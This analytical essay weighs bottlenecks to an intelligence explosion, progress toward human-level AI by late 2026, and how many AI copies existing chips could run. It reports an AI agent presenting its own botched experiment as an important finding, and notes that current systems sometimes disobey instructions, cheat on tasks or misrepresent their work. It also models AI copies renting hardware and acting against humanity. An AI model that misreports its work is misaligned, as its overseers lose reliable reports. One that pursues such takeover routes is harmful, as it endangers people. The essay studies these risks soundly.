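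The same rule applies to improvements in software. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) imagine that AI depends on two procedures and that AI researchers can make only one more efficient. Progress is quick at first, but it stalls once the other procedure uses nearly all the compute. They call this a growth spurt and think spurts are likely. A spurt also ends if a procedure gets close to its natural limit. For example, code that already runs at 50% efficiency can become at most twice as efficient.

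### Can more researchers make up for scarce compute?

Compute for experiments may be the most serious of these bottlenecks. Good researchers can partly make up for a shortage by designing experiments carefully, skipping those that would teach them little, and testing ideas on small models first. But eventually they need compute to find out whether an idea works.

The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, researchers and compute are substitutes, and enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, like drivers and trucks: extra drivers are of little use once every truck has one. At 0, extra researchers add nothing without more compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard formula for combining the two:

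F = [γ · K^ρ + (1−γ) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

F is total research effort, K is the compute available for research, L is the amount of research labor, and γ is the weight on compute.

In a software-driven explosion, L grows quickly while K stays roughly fixed. If σ is above 1, F can keep growing, and the outcome depends on the returns to research effort (r), as in the model without bottlenecks. If σ is below 1, F has a ceiling no matter how many researchers are added. Progress could then keep accelerating only if ideas became easier to find, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

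The height of that ceiling depends on σ. If labor and compute start out equally important, unlimited labor would double research effort when σ is 0.5, but multiply it by 16 when σ is 0.8 and by 512 when σ is 0.9. Getting near the higher ceilings would take an enormous number of researchers. Still, if σ is only slightly below 1, research could speed up a great deal before scarce compute held it back.

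Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They assumed that each company chose the cheapest mix of staff and compute for its research. A company should then shift toward compute when wages rise relative to the price of compute, and they could infer σ from the size of the shift. If σ were 2, for example, a 10% rise in relative wages would increase compute per employee by about 20%.

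In their baseline version, σ was 2.58, so compute and researchers looked like strong substitutes. They then tried a version in which the scarce input is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the scale of its largest models. This could be the right measure if methods that work on small models often fail on large ones. The estimate fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without more large experiments.

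The two versions give different results because compute became much cheaper relative to wages, while the largest training runs grew so fast that a single experiment at that scale became more expensive. In both versions, companies spent a growing share of their research money on compute. If compute was getting cheaper, this suggests that it was replacing researchers, but if experiments were getting more expensive, it suggests that companies couldn't do without those experiments.

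One reason to prefer the second version is that taking the size of training runs into account changed the estimate drastically, which should not have happened if total compute were all that mattered. But the data for this version are very weak. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption held constant the number of large experiments, one of the two inputs they were studying. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about nine times as much compute on experiments as on final training runs that year. The two figures may define research differently, but the gap between them is another reason to doubt the assumption.

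The baseline estimate is also fragile. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices another way. They describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar, but this one moved the estimate below the threshold of 1. The difference between 0.89 and 1 is not statistically significant, however. With 27 observations from four companies, the study shows what the answer depends on but doesn't establish whether scarce compute would stop an intelligence explosion.

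Whether scarce compute would stop an intelligence explosion depends largely on how well researchers can predict the behavior of large models from small experiments. Chan and colleagues point out that some extrapolation from very small scales is already possible and that further research could improve it. More efficient algorithms reduce the compute needed for experiments and for the largest training runs in the same proportion, so they would not remove the bottleneck by themselves. Cunningham and colleagues suggest measuring the bottleneck directly by randomly giving research teams different amounts of labor and compute. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

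Training compute could also be a bottleneck if better algorithms need larger training runs to be useful. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals min(A, T) · T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T stays fixed, capability can't rise above T², however good the algorithms become. Real algorithms depend less on scale, but the example shows how an explosion in software quality could leave AI systems only moderately more capable.

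### How short can each round of improvement get?

The growth model treats progress as continuous, but AI developers improve their systems in rounds. Each system helps build the next, which must be ready before it can help build the one after. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time and shows that it determines whether growth can approach infinity at a finite date.

If each round takes three months, only eight rounds fit into two years. Each adds a finite amount, so the total must be finite. Growth can still be faster than exponential. If a system's score squares in every round, it goes from 10 to 100, then to 10,000 and then to 100 million, with a larger percentage gain each time.

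To reach infinity by a certain date, developers would have to complete infinitely many rounds before it, which is mathematically possible only if the rounds get shorter quickly enough. In a model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985, AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. Because they run on those computers, the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on. All the doublings together take four years. But if the rounds take one year, then a half, a third, a quarter, and so on, their total length grows without limit, and developers never complete infinitely many by any date.

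Ord proves that growth reaches infinity at a finite date exactly when the times taken by successive generations add up to a finite total and the improvements add up to an infinite one. Even huge improvements in each generation aren't enough if the generations don't shorten fast enough. If they do, small improvements are enough, as long as the improvements don't shrink too quickly.

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. AI can redesign its scaffold (the software that surrounds a model and lets it use tools) in seconds, but designing a better method for the main training run takes months, and replacing the technology that prints the most advanced chips could take decades. Since the fastest loops affect only a small part of what makes AI better at research, he expects them to run out of improvements quickly if nothing else changes. He finds it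 plausible that progress would accelerate while automation shortened generation times, settle into very fast exponential growth once they could get no shorter, and finally level off.

This is a problem for the 17-month example in the previous section. By the ninth doubling, software quality would be doubling in about two weeks. If training runs still took three months, developers would have to fit about six doublings, a 64-fold improvement, into a single run, or make most of their progress without waiting for new runs. Chan and colleagues suggest that developers could keep improving an existing model with further training, and that more efficient methods would let a new model reach a given level sooner. They add that nobody knows how far either approach can go.

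Ord's argument counts heavily against literal hyperbolic growth, but much less against an explosion in the weaker sense. He warns that even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring many of the same dangers, because a decade of progress would happen every year.

### Chips, factories and energy

Thorstad also argues that self-improving AI would run into physical constraints. Better hardware requires people to mine materials, build factories and equipment, and generate and distribute large amounts of energy. He accepts that AI might speed these processes up, but finds it implausible that they would all become thousands of times more efficient overnight. The chip industry already faces limits. Packing more transistors into the same area makes chips harder to power and cool, new factories cost billions of dollars, and the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom.

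These constraints slow an explosion driven by hardware more than one driven by software. A developer can put an improved AI system to work on research almost immediately, but a better chip design is of little use until someone makes the chips, which can require years of factory construction. A software-driven explosion would use existing chips, so it would not have to wait for a factory before each round of improvement, though it would still face the shortage of compute for experiments.

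Compute is also growing quickly without an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year and that the compute used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Continued growth depends on money, electricity and political consent. In the first three months of 2026, developers canceled at least 20 US data center projects because of local opposition.

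Hardware could still sustain an explosion for longer once it started. In a qualitative analysis, Forethought puts the chance that automated research would keep accelerating at about 50% if AI improved only software, 65% if it improved only chip technology, and 80% if it only expanded chip production. These rough judgments suggest that construction times are more likely to slow an explosion than to prevent one.

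Physical law guarantees that any growth must eventually stop, but we can't infer from this how far above human ability the limit is. Ord lists several possible ceilings, including the best silicon chips can do, the best neural networks can do, and the limits of available training data. He warns that people often assume an explosion would continue to the limits of intelligence itself, when it might stop well before that.

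### Could progress in one field make up for a bottleneck in another?

Better AI can help design better chips, which let developers run more AI. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research fields in which progress in one field helps research in others, together with an economy in which higher output pays for more research.

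As a simplified example of how such links can matter, suppose a 1% improvement in either software or chips speeds up progress in that field by 0.7% and in the other by 0.4%. Neither field could accelerate by itself, because 0.7% is less than the 1% needed to keep its growth rate steady. But if both improve by 1%, progress in each speeds up by 1.1%, so they accelerate together.

Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI. In it, fully automating software research and 5% of research in other fields led to a mathematical singularity within six years. They found that bottlenecks don't overturn this result if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough.

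The result depends heavily on that condition. Chan and colleagues note that nobody has data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate or how much those tasks would hold back the rest. Ord's point about generation times also applies to the literal singularity in the simulation. But the result does show that a bottleneck in one field is not enough to rule out acceleration, since progress elsewhere may relieve it. Six years is slow compared with Bostrom's scenarios, but it would still be a very short time for transforming the economy.

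### How close is self-sustaining acceleration?

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure whether AI is already improving itself fast enough for progress to keep accelerating without more human researchers or compute. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and it requires the product of three numbers to be above 1:

- **How much algorithms improve as research effort grows.** Both have roughly tripled each year, so this number is about 1.
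- **How much AI capability rises as algorithms improve.** On a scale based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score, this is about 6.5.
- **How much research effort rises as AI becomes more capable.** There is almost no direct evidence for this.

The third number therefore has to be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point on the index has to make AI research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model raised its research productivity by 15%.

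Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain by comparing Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points lower. Anthropic released Sonnet 3.7 in February 2025, and they assume that AI gave researchers no clear benefit at that time. By 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold.

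Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. In a separate METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2% to 4% per point. But the gain per point has probably been rising, so an average since early 2025 may understate what the newest systems contribute.

The threshold is just as uncertain. The assumption that algorithms become three times as efficient each year comes from a 2024 estimate for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate of tenfold a year that covers all stages. With that figure and everything else unchanged, the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. Research effort may also have grown faster than they assume, which would push the threshold back up. So the calculation is weak evidence that AI has not reached self-sustaining acceleration,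 and we can't infer from it how far away that is.

Two of the economists, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, wrote in a note for METR (2026) that they did not find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming and could not rule out a long, rapid acceleration. According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), the main gap in the evidence is that existing tests measure how good AI is at research, but not how much improving that ability speeds up the development of later systems.

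Even if AI research accelerates, other abilities might lag behind. AI agents can quickly test whether a change makes a program more efficient, and learn from the result. Chan and colleagues contrast this with fields such as biology, where real-world feedback may be slower, noisier and more expensive. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think a narrow acceleration, in software, mathematics and other work that is easy to check, is more likely in the near term than a broad one. They add that a narrow system might discover better ways of learning that then spread to everything else.

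### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

AI companies use AI far more in their research than they did a year ago. A chart from an OpenAI report, which the software developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog, shows the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. At Anthropic, the average engineer added about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But spending measures how much AI the researchers use, and lines of code are a poor measure of progress. If experiments are the slowest part of the work, writing code eight times as fast may make little difference.

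Choosing the right experiments matters more when compute is scarce, and AI seems to be getting better at choosing them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which Claude models released in 2025 made better AI research decisions than human researchers half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. But Chan and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days, and that success on benchmarks doesn't always mean higher productivity in real work.

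None of these figures measures the pace of AI progress. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues take this as a sign that AI has become much more valuable in research, but the increase doesn't show that research is moving faster. If ideas are getting harder to find, a company could need ever more help from AI just to keep progressing at the same rate.

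## Do the same obstacles stand in the way of human-level AI?

Human-level AI requires only that ordinary progress continue for a while, not that it accelerate. Developers can sustain that progress by adding researchers, chips and money, as they have for years. The premise about capability could therefore be true even if the returns to research effort (r) were well below 1. In that case, progress with fixed compute would slow but not stop, and so far compute has grown.

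### A short distance and a long one

Thorstad's argument from diminishing returns gets most of its force from compounding, so it is weaker when fewer doublings are needed. In his main example, Moore's law, the industry needed eighteen times as much research effort to keep up the pace after about 21 doublings, so each doubling took roughly 15% more effort than the one before. At that rate, after two doublings the next one takes about a third more effort than the first did. After ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, it takes four times as much, and after thirty, a billionfold improvement, about sixty times as much. An industry can usually increase its effort by a third, but a sixtyfold increase is much harder.

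Thorstad can therefore consistently doubt the singularity hypothesis while allowing that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten a "hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. He argues against a future in which AI far surpasses people, which he distinguishes from one in which AI comes to match them. He grants the second possibility only for the sake of argument, but he also cites a 2016 survey in which the median AI researcher gave even odds of human-level AI within 40 years.

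His other objections are also weaker against human-level AI, which requires a smaller advance than an intelligence explosion. Reaching it doesn't require mines, chip factories and power stations to improve a thousandfold overnight. Three-month training runs limit how often developers can produce a better model, but they don't stop developers from reaching human-level AI after a few more runs.

### How long can developers keep scaling?

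The objectors have a better case about the inputs that ordinary progress depends on. For example, if compute stopped growing, METR's time horizons would lengthen only about half as fast, according to the estimate Tadepalli used.

Each further gain also takes more resources. Scaling laws are formulas that relate a model's errors to its size, training data and training compute, usually as power laws. If ten times as much compute cuts a model's errors by 10%, for example, the next 10% cut takes another tenfold increase. Thorstad adds that in the leading versions of these laws, a shortage of one input can hold back progress even if the others are plentiful.

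The supply of chips is still growing quickly, but there are signs of a slowdown. Total capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, but Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the capacity sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales keep growing at that rate, growth in total capacity will eventually slow to match it. Developers also need chips to serve their customers, which could leave less compute for training. Sevilla (2026) estimates in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that AI models read and write, is growing much faster than the capacity to supply them.

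Electricity looks like a serious obstacle from about 2030. In *AI is going to run out of power* (Horton 2026), a former UK energy official cites a projection that US data centers for AI will grow from 5 gigawatts in 2025 to 50 by 2030. At that pace they would reach 500 gigawatts by 2035 and use more electricity than the United States now buys. *Report claims power demands may halt AI data center advances soon* (Amir 2026) covers a report by the research firm Gartner, which also suggests that access to power, rather than chips, may be the limit by 2030. Money could run short too. Horton gives an estimate of $800 billion a year for current spending on data centers, and ten times that would be about a quarter of the US economy.

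Training data may run short even sooner. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that, after 2028, new internet data will no longer arrive fast enough to sustain even today's pace of progress. In mathematics and coding, developers already get around this by letting a model attempt problems and learn from whether it succeeds. Nobody knows how well this will work in fields where checking an answer is slow or expensive. But a shortage of data should hold back human-level AI less than superintelligence, because people can still show a model how to do anything that people can do, but may struggle to produce useful examples of work better than their own.

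On these estimates, developers can keep scaling rapidly for a few more years, perhaps until around 2030, and will then slow down unless they find new sources of power and data. If AI were still far below human level by then, it might stay there for a long time, but a slowdown would matter much less if AI were already close. Halving the pace of progress would extend a two-year gap to four years and a twenty-year gap to forty.

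### How close is AI in late 2026?

Tests of whole jobs are the best guide to this, because an AI system can do most parts of a job well and still produce something that no client would accept. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses 240 projects, mostly from freelancers' past work, including animations, architectural plans, games and data analysis. The projects took professionals a median of 11.5 hours and a mean of 28.9 hours. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files, and it succeeds if people judge that its work meets the brief at least as well as the professional's and that a reasonable client would accept it.

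In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Within a year, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports 17.9% for the next version, Fable 5.1, and 41.3% for Fable 5.2, which came out in November 2026. More than half of the thirteen-month gain came between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2.

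Part of the improvement comes from better test conditions. For its newer tests, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent a desktop with more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project, and a second AI agent that criticized drafts as a demanding client would. Ordinary users could do the same, so this is no reason to discount the scores. But the steep rise doesn't prove that AI progress is accelerating, because steady improvement can produce a sudden jump in a pass rate if many projects are of similar difficulty.

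The 41.3% score understates how close AI is to human level in one way and overstates it in another, so it doesn't mean AI is two-fifths of the way there. The score is too low because each project compares the AI with a specialist, and hardly anyone could design an engagement ring, animate an advertisement and draw up a floor plan to a professional standard. Even a second specialist wouldn't match the first every time, so a human-level score is somewhere below 100%. It is too high because Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that require dealing with other people or waiting to see results, which are normal parts of most remote jobs.

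Epoch AI got less encouraging results when it tested models on its own staff's work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes a trial of six models on 11 realistic tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee. But Epoch would have rejected or revised every output if a person had submitted it. In one case, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and allowed them too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. When Hong (2026) repeated the exercise with newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, neither met the standard for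 employees.

People at the AI companies still intervene often. Anthropic's figure of 26% for August 2026 means people were closely involved in about three-quarters of its research and development work. Chan and colleagues add that current systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks or misrepresent what they have done.

AI in late 2026 is therefore not yet human-level in the sense that the risk argument needs. But AI can already complete two-fifths of these freelance projects, so the remaining gap looks much smaller than the many orders of magnitude that Thorstad's argument is about. The main uncertainty is whether the remaining failures are like the ones developers have already fixed. If they come from poor judgment, and judgment is hard to train because nobody can check it quickly, then closing the gap could take much longer than the recent scores suggest.

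### What does "human-level" mean when abilities are so uneven?

GPT-6 Astra scores 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and has helped solve long-standing open problems, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Yet it completes only 20.8% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Even technical skills don't advance together. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that the model set a record in mathematics on Epoch's capabilities index but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering.

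How long a job takes a person doesn't explain the pattern. In software, longer tasks tend to be harder for AI, which is why METR can measure progress by task length. But in freelance work, the Center for AI Safety found that success rates were flat or slightly higher on longer projects. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled musician does quickly.

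Ethan Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, uses a definition close to the one here: AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do with a computer. He concludes that Fable 5.2 "almost" meets it. He asked it to recreate a demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, and it produced a website that he thinks would have taken people months. The first version was accurate but dull, and the second was childish. Fable fixed each problem within minutes once Mollick pointed it out, but hadn't noticed any of them itself.

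If "human-level" AI must match skilled people at everything they do on a computer, the first system to qualify would be more dangerous than the term suggests. By the time AI caught up at its weakest skill, it would be far ahead at its strongest, as it already is in parts of mathematics, so AI that is merely level with people at everything may never exist. Defining the term by an average over many skills has the opposite problem, since a system with a high average can still have one weakness that stops it from finishing anything.

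The argument about risk depends on whether the remaining gaps would stop a group of AIs from carrying out a long plan without human help. Trouble with music wouldn't stop them, but failing to notice that a plan has gone wrong might, and current systems look weakest at this. GPT-6 Astra misread its own faulty experiment, and Fable needed Mollick to tell it that the course was dull. When the Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge on the freelance projects, the judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while human judges passed 6.3%. An objector can fairly say that AI lacks one of the skills it would need most. But adding a second AI as a critic did improve the work, so the weakness is not absolute.

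Uneven progress also affects how much warning people get. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could surpass people in narrow fields such as mathematics and hacking long before it does so generally, which would give society more time to respond. This weakens the argument from human-level AI, which requires broad competence, more than it weakens Carlsmith's, because he thinks hacking is one of the abilities that could confer power by itself.

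Automating physical work is much further off. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) finds that robots can perform three-quarters of the physical tasks in US jobs, though mostly in limited settings. They can compete with people on cost for only 0.3% of job tasks, and if prices fall as they have in the past, reaching 10% will take 40 years. The objection about physical limits is strong here. These limits don't stop developers from building human-level AI as defined here, which works through a computer, but they do restrict what that AI could do without people.

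### If the objections are right, the human-level period lasts longer

If AI reached human level through ordinary progress and research bottlenecks then prevented an explosion, AI would stay near human level for longer than it would if an explosion occurred. The growth model gives a rough estimate of how much longer. In Chan and colleagues' example, software becomes 512 times better after nine doublings, the first of which takes 4.5 months. The table shows how long all nine take for different values of r, with λ = 0.75 and β = 1 in the last row.

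| r | Length of each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for nine doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1.39 | 24% shorter | 17 months |
| 1 | the same | about 3 years and 4 months |
| 0.75 | 19% longer | about 7 and a half years |

Nobody knows whether getting from human-level AI to superintelligence takes a 512-fold improvement. The model also holds compute fixed, and growing compute would shorten the longer times. Even so, stronger diminishing returns mean a longer period in which AI is about as capable as people.

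The objections are not simply reassuring, because throughout those years companies would be running large numbers of systems to which the argument from human-level AI applies. If, for illustration, such systems had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the total risk would be about 1.4% over 17 months and about 7% over seven and a half years. An explosion wouldn't necessarily be safer, because it would end the human-level period by producing superintelligence, which has dangers of its own.

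A longer period would also give people more time to learn from these systems while they might still be able to check the systems' work. Thorstad worries that safety research done too early may address the wrong technology. That worry largely disappears once researchers can study human-level AI directly, so a slowdown after AI reaches human level would help safety research more than an equal delay beforehand. But people would have to learn a great deal and act on it just to offset the longer exposure. In the example above, the average annual risk would have to fall by about four-fifths, from 1% to 0.19%, for the seven and a half years to be no more dangerous than the 17 months.

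## How many copies of a human-level AI could run at once?

A single AI with the abilities of a skilled office worker would be about as dangerous to civilization as one such worker. The argument for risk from human-level AI therefore depends heavily on the premise that very many copies run at once. Researchers can try to estimate how many because this premise, unlike most of the argument, is largely about hardware.

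### Why training hardware can run so many copies

Developing an AI model takes vastly more computation than running one copy of it. During training, a language model processes a huge amount of text. For every token, the computer uses the model to make a prediction, then calculates how to adjust each of the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, while running the finished model takes about two. Training on one token therefore takes about as much computation as producing three.

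Suppose a developer trains a model on 20 trillion tokens. The same amount of compute could then produce 60 trillion tokens. If a day of human work is worth 240,000 tokens, a figure from one of the estimates below, this is 250 million days of work, or about a million people working for a year. The result depends on how much text the model has to learn from, compared with how much it has to produce to do a day's work. The size of the model doesn't affect it, because a model twice as large takes about twice as much compute per token both to train and to run.

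The copies could also start work almost immediately, because the chips that trained the model can run it as soon as training ends. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, cites an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that these chips could run "millions" of copies. A company would need years to hire and train a million people.

### Three estimates

Karnofsky's estimate on Cold Takes, several hundred million copies, is the largest of the three. He assumes that training a human-level system takes about 10^30 operations and that running one copy takes about 10^14 operations per second, or about 3.15 × 10^21 a year. The computation used for training would therefore be enough to run about 300 million copies for a year. He took his inputs from a report in which the researcher Ajeya Cotra used the human brain as a guide to how much computation AI would need. Karnofsky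 was describing a system that might exist around 2036.

In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (October 2025), Epoch AI started instead from chips that already existed. It estimated that OpenAI had computing capacity equal to 1.1 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, and that 44% of this capacity was running models rather than training them or carrying out experiments. That share could produce 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day with GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time. A separate calculation from the number of ChatGPT messages gave about 20 trillion. Epoch AI combined the two results into an estimate of 19 trillion.

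Epoch AI then converted tokens into days of human work in two ways, which gave very different answers. People think at about 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. If GPT-5 needs as many tokens as a person to do the same work, OpenAI could deploy about 80 million digital workers. But in METR's tests, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. That would mean only 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch AI's combined estimate was 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

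The estimate shows how many workers the hardware could support if AI could do whole jobs at the same cost. It doesn't mean that OpenAI could have replaced 7 million employees, because these workers are equivalent to people only on tasks that AI can already do.

A digital worker is a quantity of work and doesn't necessarily correspond to one running copy, but here the number of workers is close to the number of copies. Sevilla takes 35 tokens a second as roughly the slowest speed users find acceptable. A copy running at that speed all day would produce about 3 million tokens, so 19 trillion tokens a day would take about 6 million copies running at once.

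Chan and colleagues applied Epoch AI's method to AI research in 2026. They assumed OpenAI had a capacity on the order of 10 trillion tokens a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models had produced an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Counting 500,000 tokens as one researcher's working day gives 20 million researchers. They allow for a roughly tenfold error in either direction, so their range is 2 million to 200 million.

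The weakest step is again the conversion from tokens to work. An AI that runs for eight hours may not achieve as much as an expert would in that time, so a day's worth of expert research might take far more than 500,000 tokens. Chan and colleagues also assume that expert-level AI will cost about as much to run as today's systems.

### Why the estimates differ

The Cold Takes figure is about 40 times as high as Epoch AI's, mainly because Karnofsky assumed far more hardware. His training run would take 10^30 operations, or about 2.7 × 10^27 a day if spread over a year. Epoch AI estimated that the chips OpenAI used to run models could perform about 10^25 a day, so they would have needed about 270 years to do the same amount of computation.

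The two estimates differ by only about a factor of two in how much computation a day's work takes. Eight hours at Karnofsky's 10^14 operations per second is about 2.9 × 10^18 operations. Dividing OpenAI's 10^25 operations by 7 million workers gives about 1.4 × 10^18 each. Each of Karnofsky's copies also works 24 hours a day, the equivalent of three eight-hour workdays, so the estimates differ less in the number of workers than in hardware.

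This agreement doesn't show that either figure is right. When Epoch AI instead divided OpenAI's computing power by that of a human brain, it got about 100,000 workers rather than 7 million. It put the brain's computing power at 10^15 operations per second, ten times Karnofsky's figure for one copy. The estimate by Chan and colleagues doesn't independently confirm Epoch AI's, because it applies the same method to the same company.

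If human-level AI arrived soon, the estimates based on existing chips would be the better guide, but they need updating because Sevilla finds that the world's capacity to run a model of a given size is growing 3.4-fold a year. If OpenAI's capacity grew at that rate after October 2025, the company could run about 24 million digital workers a year later, up from 7 million.

### What if human-level work takes much more computation?

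All three estimates could be far too high if the first human-level AI needs a lot of computation to run. Developers can improve a model by training it more or by letting it use more computation on each task, for example to reason at length before answering. Ord cites research suggesting that ten times as much computation per task can help as much as three to ten times as much training, although the gains often level off after a few tenfold increases.

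If developers reached human level by using 100 times as much computation per task, the same chips could run only 1% as many copies. Epoch AI's figure of 7 million digital workers would fall to 70,000, and the bottom of Chan and colleagues' range would fall to 20,000. Seventy thousand skilled workers would match the workforce of a large company, and it is hard to see how they could overpower humanity by numbers alone.

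Long projects may also take more computing resources because a model working on one has to keep a lot of earlier text available, which increases the resources needed to produce each new token. Sevilla calculates that a leading open model running on all of Nvidia's newest chips at the end of 2025 could produce 20 billion tokens per second if each request contained 8,000 tokens of text. With 128,000 tokens in each request, it could produce only 500 million per second, a fortieth as many. A plan to take power from humanity would presumably involve many long projects.

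High running costs might not last long, however. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), Epoch AI reports that prices are falling 13-fold a year. At that rate, a hundredfold increase in cost would be reversed in less than two years. But past price declines may not predict future ones reliably. Chan and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a given level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test, and part of that decline came from better chips.

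High initial running costs therefore matter most if AI stays near human level only briefly. If research bottlenecks kept it there for several years, developers would have time to make it cheaper to run, although the same bottlenecks would also slow that work.

### How far do chips limit the population?

The objection about physical limits is strongest here, because every copy needs chips and electricity. According to Epoch AI, the world had the equivalent of about 12 million H100s in use at the end of 2025, assuming new chips take six months to come into service. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had about 20% to 30% of the total. In Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI, the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s supports 7 million digital workers. At that ratio, all 12 million would support about 175 million.

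The world has roughly 3.5 billion workers. Even if every AI chip in 2025 had done nothing but run copies, the AI workforce would have been only about 5% as large. OpenAI's 7 million copies would have been more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer, but only 0.2% of the world's workers. Cold Takes argues that AIs hostile to humanity would be a "civilization-level problem" if their population were in the same ballpark as the human one, but the hardware of 2025 could have run far too few copies for that.

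That gap is closing because the world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, the 175 million would become nearly 600 million by the end of 2026, or about a sixth of the human workforce. Epoch AI's *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (2026) similarly concludes that the growing supply of chips could support more AI agents than the United States has workers. Whether that many copies could act effectively against people depends on their goals and on how well they cooperate.

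Karnofsky expects the copies to earn money and use it to rent more hardware, which could quickly take their number into the billions. The supply of chips makes this harder, because the copies could quickly rent existing chips but would have to wait for more to be manufactured. At 2025 efficiency, a billion digital workers would need the equivalent of about 70 million H100s, nearly six times the world's total at the end of that year. Expanding the supply that much takes years, and a shortage of electricity could slow it further from about 2030.

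A delay in reaching human-level AI could make the initial population larger. If ideas are hard to find and developers need two more years, they will have more chips by the time they succeed. With capacity growing 3.4-fold a year, they could run about 12 times as many copies from the start. Cold Takes also says that assuming a later date than 2036 would only increase its estimates. This doesn't apply if a shortage of chips or power causes the delay, because capacity would then grow more slowly.

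### Would companies really run that many?

Running copies of an AI takes chips that could be used to train new models or run experiments. If OpenAI had switched all its chips to running models in October 2025, it could have had a little over twice as many digital workers, but it would have had to stop developing new models. A company that expects its next model to be better has good reason not to make that switch.

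Serving paying customers leaves fewer chips for AI research, but it doesn't reduce the population that matters for the risk argument, which includes copies doing other work, such as writing software for a bank. An intelligence explosion needs a large number of AIs working on AI research, whereas the argument for risk from human-level AI counts all of them, whatever their job.

There is little sign that customers will leave the chips idle. In Epoch AI's example, a software engineer might earn $50 to $100 for an hour of debugging, while GPT-5 would cost $1 to $10 if it could do the same task. Sevilla estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, roughly three times as fast as the capacity to supply them.

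So far, companies use far fewer AI workers in their own research than their chips could support. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August its research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays (each eight hours of an AI agent's running time) for every day of human work. Before June, the agents ran for fewer total hours than the researchers worked.

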